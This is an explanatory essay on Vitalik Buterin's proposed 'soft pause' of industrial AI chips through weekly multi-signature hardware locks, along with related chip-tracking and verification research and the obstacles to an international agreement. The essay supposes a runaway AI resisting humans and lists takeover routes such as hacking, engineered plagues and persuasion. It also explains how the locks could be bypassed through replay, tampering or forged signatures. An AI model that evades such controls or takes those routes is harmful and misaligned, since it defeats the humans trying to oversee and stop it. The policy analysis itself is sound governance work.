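# Vitalik Buterin's proposal for a soft pause on industrial-scale AI hardware

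## What Buterin proposed and his case for it

In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed that the world prepare a way to shut off 90 to 99 percent of available computing power for a year or two if AI became dangerous. The pause is "soft" because the rest would keep running. Buterin (2025) offered the idea as a fallback, in a few paragraphs of *d/acc*, a long essay on other subjects.

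Buterin's background is in cryptography, not AI research. In 2013 he devised Ethereum (Roberts, 2026), a blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers keep in sync with no single company or government in charge. People who build such systems spend much of their time working out how parties who do not trust each other can jointly control something. With the chip at the centre of his proposal, Buterin is trying to apply that expertise to AI.

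Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI systems. Training is the long calculation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. The most capable systems do both on specialised chips that companies pack by the thousand into data centres, and these chips are the industrial-scale hardware in Buterin's proposal. He leaves out laptops, phones and home graphics cards, which can run smaller models. Compute appeals to people who want to regulate AI because chips are physical objects that an inspector can find, count and turn off.

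The "d/acc" in the essay's title stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin introduced the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for markets to build it. Buterin shared much of the enthusiasm but argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone would not find the right direction. Under d/acc, people would speed up technologies that help them defend themselves, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software, without handing more power to a central authority. He thinks the defensive and democratic halves need each other because free societies do well where defence is easy, whereas he expects easy attack to lead to fighting until the strongest party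 rules. The idea quickly found backers, including the startup incubator Entrepreneur First, which launched a programme inspired by the 2023 essay, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin about the idea on its podcast.

### The objection that prompted it

Buterin found the criticism of d/acc from people working on AI safety the most compelling. They expected AI to match human abilities in about three years and to reach superintelligence about three years after that. Building good defences would be a fine plan if strong AI were fifty years away, they told him, but on their timeline the defences would come too late. They argued that slowing the dangerous technology was also necessary, and that this would take regulation strong enough to upset powerful people. Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered nothing specific on this point beyond "vague appeals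 to not build risky forms of superintelligence".

Buterin's support for a hardware pause is conditional. He asked what regulation he would support in "the least convenient world", where the risk from AI is high and superintelligence is perhaps five years away. He did not say that this is the actual world, and near the end of the same essay he wrote that superintelligence might take five years or fifty. Even in the inconvenient world, he would start with legal liability and would support a pause only if someone convinced him that something more "muscular" was needed.

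This caution follows from the rest of the essay, where he argues against slowing technology as a general strategy. He writes that technology and growth have done people a great deal of good, so delay means losing large benefits, and that unless the world is totalitarian, the most skilful cheaters get ahead. He accepts that restraint sometimes works, citing nuclear non-proliferation so far as one example, but not that it can work forever. He also distrusts central control imposed for safety, because the central authority is often the source of the danger. His main example is Covid, when the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. A worldwide cut in compute would slow technology and require someone to control it, so the proposal conflicts with both of these views. Much of its design looks like an attempt to limit the harm. The cut would be temporary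 and reserved for an emergency, and no single body would control it.

### Liability as the first resort

Before making his proposal, Buterin gave two warnings about AI regulation. The first is that rules tend to be "overfitted", a statistical term for models that match existing data so closely that they fail on new data. His example is SB-1047, a 2024 California bill. It required safety testing before release for models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model, and it made developers liable if they took insufficient care. Many opponents called the bill a threat to open-source AI. Buterin disagreed, because the thresholds were so high that even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below them. But in hindsight, the bill's reliance on training cost bothered him. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained its V3 model, then among the best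 available, for about $6 million, and newer models such as OpenAI's o1 were shifting costs from training to inference.

Buterin also warns about militaries, which he considers the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster because they are willing to do frightening things and make mistakes while doing them. Yet a government that passes a safety law will, by default, exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it.

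Liability, the rule that whoever causes legally recognised damage can be sued for it, handles the first problem well. It is not tied to any technology, so it cannot go out of date as SB-1047's thresholds did. Buterin would place it mainly on users, who decide what an AI is for. He expects this to favour AI that works as an extension of a person ("mecha suits for the human mind") over AI that acts for itself. Since some users are anonymous or could never pay for a catastrophe, he would also hold liable the firms that offer AI as a service and the developers who build it. He also suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to do catastrophic harm, which would give everyone with a server or a biology laboratory a reason to secure it. He concedes that liability does nothing against militaries, and this is the largest gap the hardware proposal has to fill.

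### The size of the cut and the value of the time

Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its available compute by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years when a "critical period" arrives. A 90 percent cut would leave ten times as much compute as a 99 percent cut, and Buterin does not choose between them. He also sets no test for when a critical period has begun, beyond "warning signs" that an AI close to superintelligence has started doing things that risk catastrophe.

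Buterin writes that the value of one or two years "should not be overstated", but he evidently meant "understated", because he goes on to claim that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He offers no evidence for the ratio, and it is best read as a figure of speech. It is plausible, though, that an alarm serious enough to make governments switch off most of the world's AI chips would also make them take the problem seriously. They would use the time to build the defences in his d/acc programme. Buterin lists three ways in which an AI might take over (hacking computers, releasing an engineered plague, and talking people into trusting it or distrusting one another) and proposes a defence against each. If nobody builds those defences during the pause, the world will be about as exposed afterwards as it was before.

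Buterin notes that others had already explored registering AI hardware and verifying its location as ways to carry out a pause. He proposes a more advanced version, a chip that lets industrial-scale hardware keep running only if three international bodies sign for it every week.

### Six reasons

Buterin gives six reasons for thinking that this arrangement captures most of the benefit of a pause at an acceptable risk. The simplest is that if the warning signs came, people would want to go through the transition more slowly, and they currently have no way to do so. He adds that having this ability, without using it, would cost developers little. A dormant switch mostly avoids the costs that a ban on building data centres imposes from the day it takes effect, although somebody has to design the switch and put it into the chips well before the emergency.

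Because the target is below 100 percent, the pause could still work if some hardware escaped it. Nobody would need to put what Buterin calls "spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops", or force harsh measures on small countries that refuse to take part. This is probably the proposal's best political feature, because the last few percent of the world's compute would be by far the most intrusive to reach, and Buterin excludes them from the start.

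Buterin also counts the inconvenience of going online once a week for a signature as a safeguard, because it would create strong pressure against extending the scheme to consumer devices. This is weaker than his related arguments, since most phones and laptops already connect to the internet every day and their owners might never notice a weekly check in the background. Consumer devices' small share of compute is a stronger safeguard against extending the scheme to them.

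The two remaining reasons answer his own warnings about regulation. On overfitting, he argues that hardware control is robust to changes in technology because the quality of AI systems has depended heavily on compute through several generations, especially in the early versions of a new approach. The shift of spending toward inference supports him, since a chip that stops can neither train a model nor run one. DeepSeek's cheap training run weakens his case, because if good methods can substitute for chips, a tenfold cut in compute reduces what AI can do by less than tenfold. He also describes a use for the switch that has little to do with buying time. Cutting compute by a factor of ten to a hundred, he writes, could decide whether a runaway AI wins or loses "a fast-paced battle against humans trying to stop it". For that use, the speed of the cut matters more than whether it lasts one year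 or two.

Buterin argues that the mechanism would resist military exemptions because the signatures would be the same for every device. The signing bodies could not keep one customer's chips running without keeping everyone's running, and random inspections could check that the hardware was in place. A law ordering data centres to shut down would lack this safeguard, and he expects it would gradually gain exceptions for armies and other favoured users. This reason matters most of the six because it is the only part of his regulatory scheme that bears on the actors he fears most. It holds only for chips that contain the mechanism, so a state able to make its own chips without it could exempt itself.

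### An equal limit for everyone

When Buterin wrote, governments were already considering hardware regulation, mainly export controls to keep advanced chips from rival countries. He objects to the attitude behind them, "we trust our side, but not the other side". He has the same objection to the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should race to a decisive lead in AI. In Buterin's summary, the United States would then more or less force China to sign a protocol limiting how many machines it may run. Both men's plans involve a cap on compute, but they differ on who sets it and who is exempt. Buterin thinks Aschenbrenner's plan could combine the dangers of an arms race with those of concentrated power. If people must be limited, he writes, it is better "to limit everyone on an equal footing" and to do the hard work of organising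 that together.

Buterin says that both liability and the hardware pause "have holes in them" and are "temporary stopgaps", because a laptop can probably do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. If that estimate is right, the laptops he deliberately left free of controls would, within about five years, be able to do whatever had been frightening enough to justify the pause. A cut lasting one to two years fits within that period, but a policy of repeated or indefinite cuts would not.

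### The idea since 2025

Buterin returned to the pause in December 2025, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building AI data centres. Sanders wanted to give democracy time to catch up and to keep the gains from going only to the richest. Buterin replied on X on 17 December to another user's post about the plan rather than to Sanders, according to *Vitalik Proposes Crypto Solutions to Cut AI Energy Use*.

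Buterin's post, reproduced in *Vitalik* (Brenda, 2026), gives arguments for and against the moratorium, although Basu presented it as a rebuttal in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data Centres*. His first argument for the moratorium is "slowdown gud". He also liked that it opened a discussion about treating very large clusters differently from consumer hardware, a point that ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) also reported. Against it, he thought companies could easily get around a moratorium, and he wrote that "the more useful thing" is a "pause button", giving the same figures as in January, a cut in compute of 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. Some coverage misstated these figures. *Vitalik Proposes Crypto Solutions* has compute falling by 90 to 99 percent "within a year or two",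 which mistakes the length of the pause for the time taken to reach it.

A moratorium keeps the number of data centres from growing but leaves every existing chip running, while the pause button lets the number grow and stops most of them later. A country could adopt both. The post does suggest a change of emphasis, since Buterin now recommended building the button without first asking whether liability had failed, but such a short social media post may have left out conditions. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, records that in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to enact his moratorium, by then with "the safety of humanity" as its stated purpose.

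Buterin published his next long statement on AI strategy, *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), on 28 November 2026. In it he disagrees with the essayist Scott Alexander about what people inside AI companies should do if they believe the technology could end the world. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which means resigning and telling the press and governments why. Alexander opposes it because he wants to keep what he calls plan C possible. Under that plan, the most safety-minded companies build as large a lead as they can, pause among themselves at the brink of superintelligence, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

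Buterin makes the same objection he had made to Aschenbrenner, that both plans start from the premise that "we are the good guys" and conclude that the good guys should go faster. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his argument that if several groups reasoned this way, they would end up racing one another, each treating the others' progress as a threat. He was still not fully persuaded that superintelligence is close. He claimed only "medium confidence" in all of it, and in one part of the essay he considers how he would approach AI safety if he were more "ASI-pilled" (convinced about artificial superintelligence).

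One EconoTimes article lists among his remedies the wide distribution of defensive AI tools and a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) across several jurisdictions so that no one organisation held the full set. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. The sandbox resembles the weekly signatures in that several parties hold pieces of something none of them can use alone, but it governs a particular model rather than chips. Neither article mentions a hardware pause, but two short news items are weak evidence that he has given it up.

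In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice is for everyone, governments included, to agree on a mutual pause, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He and Buterin disagree about what a conscientious person should do while no such agreement exists.

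## How the weekly-signature chip would work

A soft pause with today's hardware would have to start with finding the chips, which is the purpose of the registers and location checks Buterin mentions. Governments and companies have made much more progress on finding chips than on stopping them.

### Registers and location checks

A register lists who owns which chips and where they keep them. Since owners can lie or secretly resell chips, a regulator also needs location verification, a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. Usually, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a one-millisecond round trip means the chip is within about 150 kilometres. Network delays make the estimate less precise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20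 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The method also cannot show who is renting a chip over the internet, and a well-resourced adversary could fake a chip's location.

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, already has such a tool. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which so far monitors more than 100,000 chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia gave no start date and, according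 to Voltgrid News, did not say what would happen to companies that refuse.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some check of this kind for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Either timed messages or "periodic" audits of the buyer's premises would satisfy it. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that unless inspections are random, owners will move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Buterin's scheme specifies random inspections.

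The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's November announcement makes Foster's account easier to believe, as does a demonstration of delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, mentioned in Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026, but it probably will soon. The last senator whose approval it needed had just agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), and Congress has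 passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

Even with a perfect register of chips, a government would still have to cut the electricity to data centres or order their owners to switch them off, and it could do either only where people obey its orders. The Chip Security Act would also leave a large gap because it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. Nvidia has accepted tracking but rejected off-switches. In August 2025 it wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

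### From three signatures to a stopped processor

Buterin describes his chip in two sentences and doesn't specify the engineering, but the cryptography it needs is standard. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Three international bodies would each hold a secret key. Manufacturers would put the three matching public keys into a trusted hardware chip in each piece of industrial-scale AI hardware. This tamper-resistant chip would control the main processor.

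Once a week, the three signing bodies would each sign the same short message, such as "all chips may run until next Sunday". Data centres would download the message and its signatures and pass them to their chips. Each trusted hardware chip would check that all three signatures were valid and that the message was new. If so, the processor would run for another week. Otherwise, it would stop at the end of the current week.

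The chips stop when permission does not arrive, so nobody has to send an order to stop. Engineers call this a dead man's switch. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that this design is necessary because no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

A dead man's switch is slow. If the signing bodies decided on a pause the day after they signed, every covered chip would keep running for six more days. A week could easily be too long in the fight with a runaway AI that Buterin has in mind. Daily signatures would shorten the wait but would also give the signing bodies seven times as many chances to miss one.

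### One message for every chip

Most licensing designs give each chip its own permit. The signed message in Buterin's proposal isn't tied to a particular device, so anyone with a copy can use it on any chip. As long as the signing bodies publish the message, they can't authorize some chips without authorizing all of them.

The three bodies could sign the weekly message in secret and give it to a few favoured armies, whose chips would keep running while everyone else's stopped. This is presumably why Buterin suggests that chips might also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures "were published on a blockchain". A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Some of these proofs are also very short, which matters more here because a small chip could confirm that the signatures appear in the blockchain's public record without downloading the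 record. Any message that worked on an army's chips would then be available to everybody. The chips would also need a dependable way to recognise the real blockchain, or someone could substitute a private imitation.

Leaving the device name out of a message makes it harder to stop owners from reusing old permissions. In Petrie's 2025 design, the chip generates a fresh random number and the regulator signs it, so last month's licence no longer works. But that signature permits only one chip to run, and individual permits would let regulators favour some owners over others. Buterin's messages would have to carry a number or date instead. If they carried numbers, each chip would record the ones it had used and reject them if they were reused, which takes memory that the owner cannot rewrite. At one bit per weekly message, five years would use 260 bits. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement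 of AI Chip Export Controls*, guesses that existing AI chips have tens or hundreds of such bits to spare. Even with numbered messages, a chip stored unused for a year could use that year's 52 messages to keep running during a pause. Preventing this would require an internal clock that the owner could not turn back.

Withholding the signature would also stop every covered chip completely instead of slowing it down. The pause is "soft" only because hardware without the lock would keep running, such as consumer devices, older chips and chips from countries that stayed out. The size of the cut would depend on how much of the world's computing power came from such hardware, so the signing bodies could not choose between a 90 percent cut and a 99 percent cut during an emergency. They also could not spare a hospital that relied on covered chips, or stop a weapons laboratory that used old ones.

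*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a variant in which a chip with an expired licence may run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down. If every covered chip ran at 5 percent of its normal speed, for example, owners could continue their most important work. Buterin does not discuss this option, but it seems closer to what he wants than a complete shutdown.

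### The cost of three vetoes

Because the chips need all three signatures, any one signing body can start a pause, either deliberately by declining to sign or by accident. All three have to agree before the pause ends.

If each of the three bodies independently had a 0.1 percent chance of missing a given week's signature, the chance of all three signing that week would be 0.999³, or about 99.7 percent. The chance of all three signing in all 52 weeks of the year would be 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 86 percent, so there would be about a 14 percent chance that the world's AI data centres stopped by mistake at least once. If the chips accepted any two of the three signatures, a mistaken stop would require two bodies to fail in the same week, and the yearly risk would fall to about 0.02 percent. The 0.1 percent figure is illustrative, and real failures might not be independent, since a war or cyberattack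 could disrupt several bodies at once.

If the chips accepted two signatures instead of three, no body could start a pause alone, and a thief would need only two secret keys to keep chips running. A grace period might be a better fix. If the bodies still signed weekly but each message lasted two weeks, the chips would halt by accident only if signing failed two weeks in a row. The yearly risk of an accidental halt would be about 0.05 percent and every body would keep its veto, but a deliberate stop could take up to two weeks.

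If the chips' public keys cannot change, one body losing its secret key and every backup would permanently stop all covered chips, because nobody could produce a valid message again. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, although each one gives a thief another copy to steal.

### Chips already in data centres

Manufacturers cannot add the lock to chips they have already sold, so the share of compute it covers would start at zero and rise as new chips arrived. Suppose installed compute doubles every *d* months, every new chip has the lock, and nobody retires old chips. After *t* months, the old chips make up 2^(−*t*/*d*) of the total, so the covered share is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*d*). That share reaches 90 percent after 3.3*d* months and 99 percent after 6.6*d* months.

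*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every 10 months. At that rate, the switch would cover 90 percent of compute in 33 months and 99 percent in 66 months. If the doubling time fell to six months, it would reach those levels in about 20 and 40 months. Retiring old chips would also shorten these times.

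The 99 percent target is very sensitive to chips made without the lock. If they supply 5 percent of new compute, perhaps because one country makes its own, coverage takes about 4.2*d* to reach 90 percent, or 42 months at the 10-month rate. It can never reach 99 percent, because it cannot rise above 95 percent.

These waits begin only when locked chips go on sale. In 2024 Petrie estimated that getting a robust hardware lock into new chips would take two to four years. With another 33 months added, a government that decided on the scheme today would have a 90 percent switch in roughly five to seven years. This delay is probably the mechanism's most serious practical weakness, because Buterin made his proposal nearly two years ago for a world in which superintelligence might be five years away.

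### A faster route through firmware

Petrie's 2024 paper describes a version of offline licensing that might get around the delay. Under offline licensing, a chip works only for a limited time or amount of use before it needs a new signed licence. Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security and Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND had already proposed the idea in broader reports on chip-based governance, and had suggested ways to measure a chip's use. Petrie wanted the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver through firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip.

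Petrie's licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.65 billion cycles a second. The chip counts down as it runs and stops at zero. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 already has most of what this needs, because it runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer and blocks a return to older versions. Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and that a finished version could reach new and existing chips within a year.

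If that worked, most of the wait for coverage would disappear. But owners would have to install an update that lets someone else switch off their chips. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law where possible, and otherwise making it a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty. These ideas are reasonable for customers who want to stay on good terms with Nvidia and the US government, but less promising for a military that already has the chips it needs.

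Petrie also suggested having several regulators sign each licence, or perhaps two-thirds of them, in case one regulator's key leaked. Buterin's main addition to this design is therefore the message that names no device, not the use of multiple signatures. He would also need to prevent the manufacturer from bypassing the lock. If the lock is in firmware, whoever controls the key that signs Nvidia's firmware could release a version without it, and the three international bodies could not stop them.

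*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) includes a less ambitious scheme, in which chips need periodic authorisation from the company that provides the compute. It presents firmware measures as an imperfect way to reduce smuggling, for use alongside export controls. Imperfect security may be enough for export controls, which still do some good if a few smuggled chips work. A soft pause can also tolerate some chips running without authorisation, but it would fail if a method of unlocking them spread to thousands of chips.

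### Tampering and codebreaking

People with physical access to trusted hardware have repeatedly defeated it, and the owners of AI chips would have that access for years. Petrie accepts that the firmware lock is vulnerable to such attacks, but he thinks they might be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

Petrie's 2025 design tries to make tampering harder by spreading thousands of small locks across each chip. Each lock controls a piece of the chip's essential work and checks for its own licence. A lock needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. Attackers in computer security usually have to succeed only once, but here they would have to beat most of the locks without breaking the processor. Petrie mainly has in mind a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend, and treats resisting a state that attacks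 its own chips as a more ambitious goal. Buterin's scheme would have to meet that goal, since he worries most about militaries.

The 2025 locks have their public keys fixed in the silicon, so the manufacturer cannot override the locks with new firmware. But nobody can replace the keys either, so they have to withstand every advance in codebreaking for as long as the chips are in use, which could be difficult. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the signature method in Petrie's main design is affected. Such a break would do more damage to Buterin's scheme than to chip-by-chip licensing, because a single forged message would unlock every covered chip.

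Petrie anticipates the danger and recommends mixing several kinds of lock in each chip, including some that resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography. The quantum-resistant signatures would suit Buterin's scheme, but the locks without cryptography probably would not, because each depends on its own secret, shared in advance with the regulator, which brings back individual permits.

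### Rules in place of an off-switch

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes a more elaborate device. The AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip. A group of states could set the rules that the second processor enforces, and the chip would stop working unless its owner installed an update about every three months.

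These rules could be much more specific than "run" or "stop". States could cap the computation that goes into training any one model, or require joint approval for large training runs, while hospitals and offices kept using finished models. That would be much less disruptive than Buterin's all-or-nothing message, but states would have more to argue about and more complicated code to secure. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. The approach still needs an enclosure that can withstand a determined state, and a supply chain that rival governments would all trust.

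Other researchers are trying to rely less on the chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that taps a data centre's network while the owner commits to a record of the work its machines did. Inspectors could later pick random parts of the record, have a secure facility repeat the calculations, and compare the results. During a pause, this could show whether a data centre with permission to run existing models was secretly training a new one. Like a register, it could catch a violation but not stop the chips.

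This research is at an early stage. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss ways to check claims about AI systems, including repeated calculations, zero-knowledge proofs and physical sensors, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a smaller meeting on verifying AI treaties, where about 40 people from companies, universities and think tanks were still planning what to build.

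## Whether states would agree to it, and who would hold the keys

Soon after Buterin published the proposal, a user on X called it naive, arguing that pausing nearly all of the world's compute would take military enforcement and that this clearly would not happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but said almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. According to a summary on Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, he thought his pause was easier than others because the hardware would enforce it. States would make the critical decisions before the dangerous period began. A state that later wanted to defect would have to manufacture new hardware, which takes months of preparation, whereas under other pauses it could secretly flip a few switches.

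Locked chips are a good answer to part of the problem. Under an ordinary agreement, every government would have to keep its data centres off throughout the crisis while suspecting that its rivals had not. Locked chips would stay off without any further decision. But governments would still have to agree to the locks years earlier, when the danger is easier to doubt. Agreeing early does have one advantage, which is that governments would not yet know who would be ahead when the crisis came, so they could not be sure whom a pause would favour.

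### What the locks could enforce

The months of preparation protect the pause only if few countries can make advanced AI chips, which is true at the moment. American companies design most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits. According to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to the policy writer Anton Leicht, one of his reasons for not risking a pause is that democracies control this supply chain. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) goes much further than Buterin and proposes taking the chain apart. For Buterin's proposal, the concentration means that a handful of firms could put locks into most of the world's new chips.

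China matters most here because it makes its own AI chips. Suppose a country with its own factories followed the scheme until the pause began, then needed six months to start producing chips without the lock. Suppose also that its compute had been doubling every 10 months, as Nvidia's total was, and that its factories stayed on that schedule. The new chips would give it 78 percent of its pre-pause compute by the end of the first year and nearly four times that pre-pause amount by the end of the second, while everyone else was still at 1 to 10 percent of theirs. The delay would therefore offer good protection for the first six months but very little during the second year. A country that prepared in advance, stockpiled older chips or learned to remove the locks would not have to wait even six months.

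A large country could also stay out from the start. The world could meet Buterin's target without small holdouts, but a country with 15 percent of the world's compute would keep the cut below 90 percent by itself. The hardware could hold members to an agreement, but the critic on X was at least right that nothing in the design makes a large country join. Other governments would have to persuade it, deny it chips or threaten it.

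### Why the United States and China might refuse

No government has negotiated over Buterin's chip. The most detailed argument about whether governments would accept something like it is about Plan A, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in mid-2026. In Plan A, the United States and China register their AI chips and let inspectors into their data centres. Eventually the chips contain cryptographic software that lets either country halt them at any time.

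*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, considers how this would look to a senior official in Beijing or Washington. The official would be accepting a definite risk, putting the economy at the mercy of the country's greatest rival, to guard against a diffuse and uncertain one. The rival might also use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain an advantage by shutting down everyone's chips. Chinese officials might worry about an unstable American president. Both fears apply to Buterin's design if either country can control or intimidate a signing body.

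China may also see no need for a deal. The critique puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and lists Chinese leads in batteries, solar panels, industrial robots and electricity generation, among other things. A country this confident is unlikely to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to prevent its own decline. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind is usually keener on one. That is plausible, but it suggests that the two countries would seldom want a deal at the same time. Both would probably want one only if they came to fear AI more than they feared each other.

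Buterin's refusal to exempt anyone makes the agreement harder to reach. A defence ministry that used covered chips would have to admit inspectors and let three outside bodies stop its computers at a week's notice, possibly during a war. Most ministries would presumably demand unlocked chips before their governments signed. With that exemption, the scheme would not cover the actors Buterin fears most, but without it the great powers might stay out. Even a signed treaty would not reassure some readers of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog. One asked whether any American administration could be trusted to keep its word on a pause, and worried most that a military or intelligence agency would secretly break it.

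Chipmakers would resist too. Nvidia issued its August 2025 statement against kill switches days after China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Customers have reason to avoid a chip that foreigners can turn off. Buterin's lock would be less offensive than an American one, since it would stop American chips too, but a Chinese buyer could still choose a domestic chip without it. Nvidia has since accepted location tracking, so its opposition might also soften if a law required the same lock in every competitor's chips, including those from Chinese manufacturers.

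Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects pauses more broadly. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He would rather deny those countries chips and use the resulting lead to develop AI more carefully. Buterin's lock is meant to address the worry that others would carry on, by stopping both sides at once. But export controls work against a soft pause, because they encourage China to build up its own chip industry, and a strong one would make defecting easy.

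Leicht thinks politicians would pass only a unilateral pause, and that this would be worse than no pause. Buterin's scheme would have this fault if it were enacted only in American law, because much of the hardware it could stop would be in the United States, while Chinese-made chips would keep running.

### The case for a negotiated limit

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and ban research that leads toward superintelligence. Because the members would not trust each other, they would track AI chips and check how they were used. Scher and colleagues believe the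 agreement would be technically sound if states adopted it today, but admit that the political will does not exist.

The treaty would burden governments less than Buterin's pause by letting existing AI services keep running, but more by policing research for as long as superintelligence remained unsafe to build. Buterin's chips would run freely until an emergency. A government that dislikes inspectors might well prefer Buterin's switch, and one whose economy depends on AI might prefer the treaty.

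Verification does more to address secret cheating than open withdrawal. Friedman makes this objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that monitoring can help show that a state broke a rule but cannot give it a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He also disputes that verification makes trust unnecessary, because each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips, the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and whoever settles disputes. Each would also have to believe that the other was not using inspections to spy.

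*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* seems to reflect his first concern. It estimates about a 10 percent chance that a covert project would reach AI better than top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then.

A soft pause would last only a year or two, but the agreement behind it would also have to survive the five to seven years it takes to get locks into most of the world's chips. If a 50 percent risk of this kind of collapse were spread evenly over ten years, the risk over those six to nine years would be roughly 34 to 46 percent. This is a crude calculation based on a different agreement, and the risk would surely jump once the chips stopped and the costs began.

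### The objection from liberty

A global off switch would concentrate power, which makes it an odd proposal from the founder of d/acc. Some opponents of pauses object to them for this reason. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a supporter of pauses describes becoming more cautious about them after talking to a critic who opposes giving governments and committees more power. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that controls on AI carry their own risks, which grow as the controls become more severe. Turning off up to 99 percent of the world's compute is about the most severe control possible, although Buterin would limit how long it lasts.

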